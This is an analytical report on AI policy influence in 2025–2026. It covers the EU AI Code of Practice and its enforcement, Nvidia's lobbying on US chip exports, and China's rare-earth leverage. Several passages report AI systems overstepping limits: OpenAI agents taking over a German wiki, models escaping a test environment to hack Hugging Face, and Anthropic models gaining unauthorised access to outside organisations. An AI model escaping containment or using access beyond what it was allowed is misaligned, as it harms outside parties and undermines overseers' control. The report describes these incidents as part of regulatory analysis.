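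A developer that refuses to sign the Code still has every duty in the AI Act. It must find other methods of complying and show that they work equally well, as Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) explain in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Signatories can point to the Code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. However, Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* warns that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

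The Commission could have managed without signatures, because the Act allows it to give a code general validity, which would make the Code's measures the official benchmark for all companies. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati urged it not to "underplay its hand". They also thought some people in the EU had made Big Tech's signatures "the currency of the Code's success", partly to calm relations with Washington. A participant quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* said the Code would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign, so officials would give them "enough to get them to sign".

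### What changed between the drafts

The experts started work in September 2024, published a second draft that December and a third on 11 March 2025. Developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. The reported invitation list included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total. Civil society groups had one workshop, after the third draft, where they heard that only minor changes were still possible. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that all participants could engage "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops.

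The second draft divided risks into systemic risks, which developers had to assess and reduce, and additional risks, which they only had to consider. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional group, and the third draft moved it. That draft also dropped key performance indicators and gave developers more freedom in how they met the Code's safety aims, according to LexisNexis (2025). It is less clear who asked for those changes.

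Other parts of the safety chapter survived. techUK (2025), a trade association, noted that the third draft still called for independent outside evaluators, incident reports and channels for whistleblowers. Loss of human oversight, the risk closest to takeover scenarios, stayed in the compulsory group of risks. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that some members of the European Parliament complained about last-minute removals and weaker risk assessment when the final Code appeared.

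The lobbying papers are fairly good evidence of influence, but the experts may simply have found the argument convincing, since the Act ties systemic risk to the special capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can discriminate too. Companies also appear to have fought harder over copyright than over safety. A duty to check outside datasets for copyright problems became a duty to "make reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

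### The American letter

The US government opposed the Code too. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that EU regulation could "kill" AI, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American tech companies. In April, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission. The Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the Act, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory.

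The US government did not get the pause it wanted. The Code came out ten weeks after its 2 May deadline, but the third draft was already nearly a month late when the letter arrived, and the copyright dispute could easily explain further delay. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, as planned. Nemitz and Oueslati thought American companies were also refusing to sign to show support for their government, but most of the largest American developers signed a few weeks later.

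### Who signed

The day after publication, Meta and Google said they were still studying the text, and OpenAI was reviewing it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. By 1 August, 26 companies had signed, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's list had 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha as well as those in the table.

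| Developer | Decision | Reason given in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signing reflected its commitment to providing capable, secure AI to Europeans |
| Anthropic | Signed | The Code advances transparency, safety and accountability |
| Google | Signed | It hoped the Code would give Europeans access to good AI tools, but feared that the Act and the Code would slow development |
| Microsoft | Signed | It wanted to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry |
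| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only | It supported AI safety but called the copyright chapter overreach |
| Meta | Refused | The Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act |

Meta's announcement in February 2025 that it would not sign the Code looks like a bargaining move. Nemitz and Oueslati write that the announcement came months before the text was final. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta would not sign without significant changes, and in July the company said it was still undecided. The later drafts met some of the industry's demands, but Meta still refused to sign.

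Meta's refusal to sign did not cause the Code to fail, because the other large American developers had signed at least the safety chapter. No single company could have made the Code fail by refusing. If Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI had all refused too, the Commission would have had to impose the Code or let it fail.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list, nor is any other large Chinese developer. Their reasons are harder to establish than those of a company that publicly refused. They release many of their models for anyone to download, and the Act exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks, so some of these companies may have had less to gain from signing.

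### What refusal cost

Refusing has had few consequences for Meta. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine or market restriction against it under the AI Act. Meta has to defend its own methods of compliance, as does xAI for transparency and copyright, but neither has published what this costs. Nemitz and Oueslati predicted that American courts would treat refusal to follow the Code as a sign of negligence, but this is still only a prediction. Meta's chief executive was willing to sign Trump's non-binding accord in September 2026.

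Signing also burdens companies with reporting deadlines. Under the Code, signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI filed a report in September 2026 after researchers found that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and written roughly 18,000 posts there in two months. OpenAI's leaders had known about the takeover for weeks before the company commented publicly. It is unclear which obligation the report was meant to satisfy, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

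### What the Commission can do since August 2026

For a year after August 2025, nobody could enforce the binding duties on developers of new models. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on warnings from a panel of scientists during that year. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

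On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it can use several of them:

- **Information:** The office can demand documents and answers. If a developer ignores a first request, the office can send a second and then fine the company for not replying.
- **Access:** It can ask to examine a model, including its source code and weights, with as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.
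- **Market restrictions:** If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market even before it opens formal proceedings.
- **Fines:** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage takes over above a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion.

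Before imposing such a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

These powers put the Commission in a much stronger position than in 2025, when it was asking for signatures. It no longer needs a developer's consent, and unlike California under SB 53, it can stop a release. Still, blocking a popular model would anger the Europeans who use it, and a large fine could provoke the tariffs that Trump threatened. The Commission also has a team of only 36 people to evaluate models from some of the richest companies in the world (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

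The Commission sent the first requests in late August. It asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that not every developer had received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. MLex reported that recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, so the Commission can still question companies that have not signed the code.

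### Anthropic, OpenAI and the research exemption

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One topic of the requests was whether models run in environments they can't escape.

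Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing" the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both companies are full signatories. Reports of the planned investigations don't mention Meta, although MLex also linked its models to the recent hacking incidents. Signing evidently didn't protect OpenAI and Anthropic from scrutiny, but this doesn't mean that it backfired, since the Commission is looking into particular break-ins.

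They may have a good legal defence. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* similarly concludes that the exemption probably puts the incident outside the Act's reporting rules.

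A Commission official answered that the office won't enforce the Act during testing, but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. That is a reason for a regulator to want the power, but it doesn't show where the Act grants it. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase seems to describe tests that a developer deliberately runs in the real world, not accidents.

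The Commission has a better argument in OpenAI's case. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI therefore already had to secure that model and report serious incidents. If OpenAI contests a decision, the courts will have to decide whether these duties cover an internal test that also used unreleased models.

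The answer also matters for models that do damage inside the company before release, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. If the exemption is as broad as Scannell thinks, the Commission could do little about such a model until it went on sale.

### How to tell whether the Commission changes a developer's conduct

Developers may also change their conduct for reasons largely unrelated to the Commission. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack and tightened its security and monitoring. It appeared a week before news of the Commission's first requests, so the requests can't explain the pause, though approaching enforcement may have encouraged it. American regulators are also investigating both companies, and a nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the hack,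 so if OpenAI improves its test environments further, the Commission will be only one of several possible causes.

If a developer delayed a European release until it had fixed a fault the Commission found, or gave the Commission's evaluators access it had refused to everyone else, that would be better evidence of the Commission's leverage than a fine, which a rich company can pay without changing what it does. The most convincing evidence would be a binding commitment about how a company contains its models, made after the company had argued against it and still in force years later. The Commission can reopen a case if a developer breaks such a commitment.

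A developer could also respond by keeping a model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a version of Llama that could process images. That would change the developer's conduct, but Europeans would lose a product while the developer kept building and using the model elsewhere.

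## How Nvidia influenced US chip export decisions

An American president can change which AI chips China may buy just by instructing the Commerce Department, whereas the European Commission has to hear an AI developer's side before fining it. When a leader can decide alone, a company's influence may depend on whether it can make its case to that leader directly.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, met President Trump shortly before each of the two 2025 decisions that reopened the Chinese market to the company's AI chips. Huang probably had a large influence on the second decision, but China's withholding of rare earths is a strong alternative explanation for the first.

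### How chip export licences work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which products need an export licence, and for which countries and customers. It also sets the standard for reviewing applications, such as a presumption of denial, where officials refuse unless the exporter has a very good reason, or case-by-case review, where they weigh each application on its merits. The bureau can also require a licence by writing to a single company, without publishing a rule.

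Commerce also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Commerce leads the committee that decides which companies go on it, alongside the departments of State, Defense and Energy (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*).

Congress gave the executive branch these powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Commerce relied on that law to issue a chip rule in November 2026 without first asking for public comments. Biden's officials never finished their reporting rule for AI developers, but an export rule can take effect on the day the government publishes it. Congress can overrule the department only with a new law, which the president can veto.

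### From the H100 to the H20 and back

The government measures chips by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit values, so it scores about 15,800. The H20 scores about 2,400, or 15% as much, but the score does not count its fast memory, which helps it run finished models. The H200 has the same score as the H100 but more memory.

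| Date | Decision | Best Nvidia AI chip China could then buy | Score relative to the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden's officials restrict advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips | 100% |
| October 2023 | They tighten the rules to cover the H800 | H20 | 15% |
| January 2025 | They extend licensing to most of the world in the "diffusion" rule | H20 | 15% |
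| April 2025 | Trump's officials require a licence for the H20 | Nothing comparable | – |
| July 2025 | They promise to grant H20 licences | H20 | 15% |
| August 2025 | Nvidia agrees to pay 15% of its H20 revenue from China | H20 | 15% |
| December 2025 | Trump approves the H200 in return for 25% | H200 | 100% |

Nvidia got around the 2022 rule by redesigning its chips, which it could do without permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that loophole from 17 November 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

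The diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was much broader and also controlled exports of some models' weights. The bureau published it five days before Biden left office and gave companies 120 days to comply. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia benefited, but so many others opposed the rule that its own lobbying may have made little difference.

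### How Huang argued for the H20 and the H200

Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for China, so the licence requirement hurt it badly, and it took a $5.5 billion charge on stock it could no longer sell. Access to Trump was evidently not enough on its own to get the restriction lifted quickly. Huang spoke alongside him at the White House on 30 April 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia disclosed the restriction, but Trump left it in place for another two and a half months.

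Huang and other technology leaders argued that the limits weakened American companies in one of the world's largest markets and could push other countries towards Chinese AI technology, as Kurtenbach (2025) reported in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*. Huang met Trump again shortly before 14 July, when Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license the H20.

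Officials then defended the reversal in similar terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Gordon 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not want Chinese technology to become the standard. They may have found Huang's argument persuasive, or they may have used it to publicly justify a decision they had made for other reasons.

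The Trump administration had reasons besides Nvidia's lobbying to ease export controls. Trump wanted China to relax its limits on rare earths, and his officials also agreed to ease controls on chip design software and aircraft parts. Nvidia sells neither, so the concessions went well beyond what it was asking for. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, may have helped get the company's H20 chip included, but Trump might have conceded it anyway.

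The approval of H200 sales in December is stronger evidence of Huang's influence. By then Trump and Xi had agreed on a truce, and Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips, so Beijing doesn't appear to have demanded the approval. Lutnick had said that Trump was hearing from "Jensen from Nvidia, who really wants to sell those chips", and from a much larger group that urged caution. Quartz reported that Trump approved the sales the week after Huang visited the White House.

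Trump might have reached the same decision without Huang. He liked the revenue, and the chipmakers AMD and Intel also stood to benefit from the policy. By Dahl's measure, Huang's influence depends on how much more likely he made the approval. He probably made it a good deal more likely, since he was the only advocate Lutnick named and security hawks opposed it. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) also reports that Huang had largely convinced both Trump and Lutnick that selling China weaker chips would keep it dependent on the United States.

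In August, Trump suggested he might allow exports of a weakened version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. In December he ruled out Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, and approved only a chip about 18 months behind Nvidia's best.

### What the approvals cost Nvidia and what they were worth

Despite Huang's access, Nvidia had to agree in August 2025 to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. The government would lose little by refusing licences, while Nvidia had a stock of chips made only for the Chinese market. Keeping 85% of the revenue was much better for Nvidia than writing off that stock.

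Nvidia could sell the H200 elsewhere, which strengthened its bargaining position, yet the government's share rose to 25%. This may still fit the bargaining model, because the H200 was also worth far more to Chinese buyers, so there was more to divide. Analysts had estimated that Nvidia could lose as much as $15 billion a year in sales to China. If H200 sales recovered all of that, the government would receive $3.75 billion a year.

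The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the approval into a rule that January. It moved the H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and capped exports to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

But a licence only permits a sale. Chinese customers still had to want the chips, and US approval was worth little to Nvidia while Beijing discouraged purchases. Huang admitted in December that he had "no clue" whether Chinese customers would buy them. Nvidia could wait, because its forecasts included no revenue from China and it had just earned $57 billion in a quarter without any.

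### The opponents in Congress

Members of both parties objected to the 15% deal. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, thought it would encourage the government to license technology that improves China's AI. His Democratic counterpart, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said it signaled to allies and China that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee".

Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, expected pushback from Congress, the media and the bureaucracy to discourage further weakening of the controls. Four months later, Trump approved exports of a chip with more than six times the H20's processing performance.

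In the week before the H200 announcement, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have banned exports of chips such as the H200 and Blackwell to China for 30 months. The bill did not stop the January rule, and the administration was still defending sales of older Nvidia chips in November 2026. Congress was then debating its annual defence bill, and The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) connected that debate with the prospect of stricter controls.

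To stop a sale that Trump wanted, the bill's supporters needed enough votes to override his veto, while Huang had to persuade only Trump.

### How Lutnick stalled decisions that Trump had made

In 2026 the main dispute became what chips Chinese companies could get through other countries, rather than what Nvidia could sell directly to China. Much of it concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer that US officials suspected of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports, and has since said it takes export law extremely seriously.

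Caputo and Curi, who interviewed six high-level sources, report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November. Each time, Lutnick and his deputy Jeffrey Kessler delayed it. On 5 November, Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, took the dispute to Trump in the Oval Office. Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China. Trump phoned Elon Musk, who sided with the four officials, and Trump then told them to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back".

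By this account, Lutnick had a veto in practice, though no law gave him one. Trump could have dismissed him or given the job to someone else, but until he did, a decision in the Oval Office had no effect unless Commerce carried it out. Lutnick also relied on access to Trump. One official said Lutnick had previously met Trump in private to change his mind about the limits. The US government did not act as one body under the president in this case, though takeover scenarios often assume it would.

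The sources may not have been neutral. Bessent and Lutnick had been rivals since both wanted to be Treasury secretary, and the Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. But Bessent repeated the main complaint on the record, telling CNBC on 13 November that four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Curi and Caputo also checked the government's published notices and found that Commerce had added no companies to the list in more than a year.

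It is less clear how much of the delay Nvidia caused. The *New York Times* reported that Kessler abruptly stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. If that is accurate, it is the most direct evidence that the company influenced enforcement as well as policy. But Lutnick's fear of a trade war would explain much of the same behaviour, as well as why Commerce left so many other companies off the list.

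### What happened after Huang resigned

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US intelligence reportedly suspects of being a Chinese agent. Four days after Nvidia lost its best advocate, Commerce issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. This looks like a natural test of how much Huang's access had mattered.

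The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Its main provisions are:

- **Data centres:** Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, wherever it is, that provides a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. (Some news reports wrongly describe this part as applying to data centres located in the embargoed countries.)
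- **Five countries:** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer belongs to a company headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports.
- **The diffusion rule:** The bureau formally repeals it, a year and a half after promising to.

The rule's threshold for data centres is a combined processing performance of 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s. The clusters that train frontier models are far larger, so the rule could affect many ordinary cloud contracts. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

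*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But the law firm Wiley described it as "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and Morrison Foerster found both expected and unexpected changes in it. Officials are unlikely to have written and agreed on all 132 pages in four days, so Huang's resignation probably doesn't explain why they started work on the rule, though it could explain when they finished.

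Trump's approval on 5 November also came a week before the resignation, although it concerned suspected diversion in general and not necessarily this rule. His approvals in May and August had led nowhere, so something else must have changed by November. It may have been Huang's absence, or the scandal itself, which would have made inaction embarrassing even if Huang had kept his job. The Democrats had also just won the midterms, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional scrutiny. Trump was about to travel to Asia for talks with Xi (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, citing Reuters), but that could have been a reason either to hurry or to wait.

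The best clue to how the rule came about is Commerce's statement that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen the bureau issue a rule it hadn't written. Lutnick's opponents had apparently stopped waiting for Commerce and drafted the rule themselves. Their intervention was a more direct cause of the rule than Huang's departure, though the scandal may have made it much harder for Lutnick to resist.

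On 20 November, when Huang had been gone for only eight days, Bessent said that no further restrictions on sales of older Nvidia chips to China were needed (Associated Press, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). This suggests that Huang's access was not all that kept the H200 on sale, because officials might otherwise have tried to end those sales once he was gone. The period is too short for a proper test, but the remark carries weight because Bessent had fought hardest of any official for the new rule. Huang may have persuaded the administration so thoroughly that it no longer needed him to make the case, or it may have had its own reasons all along.

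The November rule could also turn out milder than it looks. Officials will review data centres' applications case by case, and the Commerce Department still issues the licences.

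## China's leverage over US AI policy

Since 2022 Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips, and since April 2025 China has restricted everyone's access to some of its rare earths. The rare earths give China a counter-chokepoint, a supply it can withhold in response to American controls. This leverage has won China the suspension of one American export control and probably sped up the return of Nvidia's H20 chip to the Chinese market. But it has not won China access to the best American chips or stopped Washington from tightening its chip rules again in November 2026.

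### Why rare earths are hard to replace

Rare earths are 17 metals used in phones, weapons, electric cars and chipmaking. Most are not especially scarce, but they are hard to separate because they are chemically so similar. In 2024 China did 61% of the world's mining of key rare earths and 91% of the refining, according to International Energy Agency figures in S&P Global's *US says China agreed to address rare earth supply concerns* (2026). China also makes around nine-tenths of the world's rare earth magnets.

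A country that opens its own mine may therefore still have to send the ore to China. Mines often take more than a decade to develop. Refineries and magnet plants take less time, but China closely guards its processing technology, as The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) notes. Investors also worry that Chinese producers will cut their prices as soon as a competitor opens. To reassure them, the Pentagon agreed in July 2025 to guarantee MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare earth mine, at least $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years. The company did not expect to open its second, much larger magnet plant until 2028.

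The metals are cheap compared with the products that need them. An electric car contains a few kilograms of magnets at most, but the factory can't finish the car without them. China can therefore do a lot of damage abroad by restricting exports, while losing little income.

### The licences of April and October 2025

China announced its first set of controls on 4 April 2025, two days after Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs. Exporters of seven rare earths, and of magnets containing them, now needed a licence from the Ministry of Commerce, which decides case by case. The rule covered sales to every country. Exports fell sharply, and several car production lines in the United States and Europe shut down.

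A licence is more flexible than a ban because officials can speed up or slow down approvals without announcing anything. Export volumes recovered in June and July, but European car suppliers complained for the rest of the year that they couldn't predict which applications would succeed.

The second set, announced on 9 October, was much broader. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) lists five more elements (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), along with processing equipment and some battery and graphite materials. China also claimed control over goods made abroad. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would have reviewed case by case any application involving advanced chips or AI with potential military uses.

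The United States has long applied similar rules to foreign-made chips. China would have had trouble enforcing its version because it doesn't control customs officers in other countries. It would have had to rely on companies' fear of losing their supplies, which was considerable after the factory closures that spring.

### What each side suspended

The two governments reached their first truce in Geneva in May 2025, after tariffs on both sides had passed 100%. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said China would "eliminate retaliation", but China kept its rare earth licensing requirements. Washington accused China of holding up approvals, and it restricted sales of chip design software and aircraft parts to China. Officials settled that dispute in London in June and in August extended the truce to November.

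Then on 29 September the Commerce Department issued its affiliates rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its Entity List. China announced its October controls ten days later, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. He and Xi Jinping reached a deal in South Korea on 30 October. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) sets out most of the terms.

| Side | What it suspended | For how long at first |
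|---|---|---|
| China | The rare earth controls of October 2025 | One year |
| China | Curbs on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Until 27 November 2026 |
| China | Tariffs announced in retaliation since March 2025 | No end date in the White House's account |
| United States | The affiliates rule | One year |
| United States | Its higher "reciprocal" tariffs | One year |
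| United States | Measures against Chinese shipping | One year |

The suspension of the affiliates rule is the best evidence that China can change American technology policy. Commerce had issued the rule only a month before the deal with China, and Trump probably would not have shelved it so soon without China's threat to restrict rare earth exports. In *AI 2027*, China's offers of a deal fail because it has too little to threaten Washington with. In reality, China had enough leverage to get an export control suspended, though the main limits on advanced chips stayed in place.

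China also kept its April licensing requirements. The White House said new general licences would mean the "de facto removal" of controls dating back to 2023, but seven months later The Express Tribune reported that China was still tightly restricting some rare earths.

### The leaders' meetings of 2026

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026 with a weaker tariff threat because the Supreme Court had struck down a core part of his tariffs, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Afterwards, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. The Chinese commerce ministry's summary of the meeting didn't mention rare earths. Henry Sanderson, an associate fellow at the Royal United Services Institute, called the American list "curious" because neodymium had never been under the April controls,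 and he took the wording to mean that China would keep its licensing system.

Neither government confirmed in May that the truce would continue, though China said an extension would benefit both countries and the rest of the world, according to NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). They extended it during Xi's visit to Washington in September, but only from 10 November to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (2026) calls the extension one of the few tangible results. The two governments also agreed at the May and September meetings to communicate better about AI risks, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

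In November, China's leverage did not stop the US Commerce Department from issuing a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). The rule took effect on the day of the meeting, and South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers halted some shipments to Chinese buyers. Yet on 24 November China extended its suspension of curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January (The News International, 2026, *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war*).

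China's threat to withhold minerals didn't prevent the rule, and China didn't carry out the threat afterwards. Beijing may have judged that the rule wasn't worth a new trade war, or it may be waiting for the leaders' next meeting, expected in Miami on 14–15 December. It can also apply pressure more quietly by restoring shipments slowly. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told the outlet that China had learned not to keep a promise all at once: "They'll do it step by step."

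### Why Washington let the H20 go

The H20 reversal of July 2025 has at least three plausible causes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named one a day after Nvidia announced the reversal. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he said (The Star, *Nvidia's resumption of AI chips to China*).

The timing is consistent with Washington releasing the chip in return for rare earths. The decision came while the two sides were trading other concessions, such as Washington lifting its limits on chip design software in July, and Chinese rare earth exports recovered in June and July. Lutnick's remark was also awkward for the administration, which had defended the April restriction on national security grounds, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, immediately attacked the inconsistency. But an official defending an unpopular decision has a reason to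 exaggerate what the country got for it, and Lutnick gave no details.

China's behaviour fits this explanation less well. Asked about the H20, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of the "politicisation, instrumentalisation and weaponisation" of technology and trade rather than welcoming a concession. Chinese officials were soon discouraging companies from buying the chip, which would be unlikely if Beijing had bargained hard for it. Perhaps Beijing wanted looser controls in general, or better chips, and the H20 was what Washington was willing to offer.

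Nvidia's lobbying is the second possible explanation for the reversal. If it was the cause, the decision should have followed contact between Jensen Huang and Trump, and it did, within days. Fox Business' *Nvidia's chips to China* says that their private meeting "led to the undoing" of the ban, but also calls the reversal a concession in a minerals deal. Huang had been making his case for months, so lobbying doesn't easily explain why he succeeded in July. It does fit the revenue share that Nvidia had to concede in August, because Washington could hardly have threatened to refuse Nvidia the licences if it had firmly promised China the chips.

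The third is that officials wanted to keep China dependent on American technology. That would explain why they chose a chip good enough to attract Chinese developers but well short of Nvidia's best. Lutnick called the H20 the "fourth-best", and it works with CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers already use. Arnie Bellini, a technology investor, told Fox Business that this software was "the silent leverage". But all of this was also true in April, when the same administration stopped the sales, so it can't explain the timing of the release.

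The rare earth shortage best explains the timing. Huang probably helped to make the H20 one of the concessions, and the argument about dependence made that concession easier to defend. Trump might well have released the chip eventually without a shortage, since he approved the far more powerful H200 that December, when the truce was already in place. Even then, some analysts thought he was buying time to negotiate over rare earths, according to Digital Watch's *Trump allows Nvidia to sell chips to approved Chinese customers*.

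### What DeepSeek changed

China also gained a different kind of leverage from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that had nothing to withhold from Americans. DeepSeek changed what people in Washington believed China could do without the best American chips, which is China's fallback if negotiations over those chips fail.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and had published the cost of V3's final training run:

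2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = about $5.6 million

That was remarkably cheap for a model of its quality, but the sum covers only the rental value of the chips during that run. It leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the additional training that produced R1. Many people took it for the full cost of the model. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

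Opponents of export controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, or had even taught Chinese engineers to manage with less. Supporters replied that the controls had come too late, because DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, which were legal to sell to China until late 2023. They could also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued that the H20 had "played a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek.

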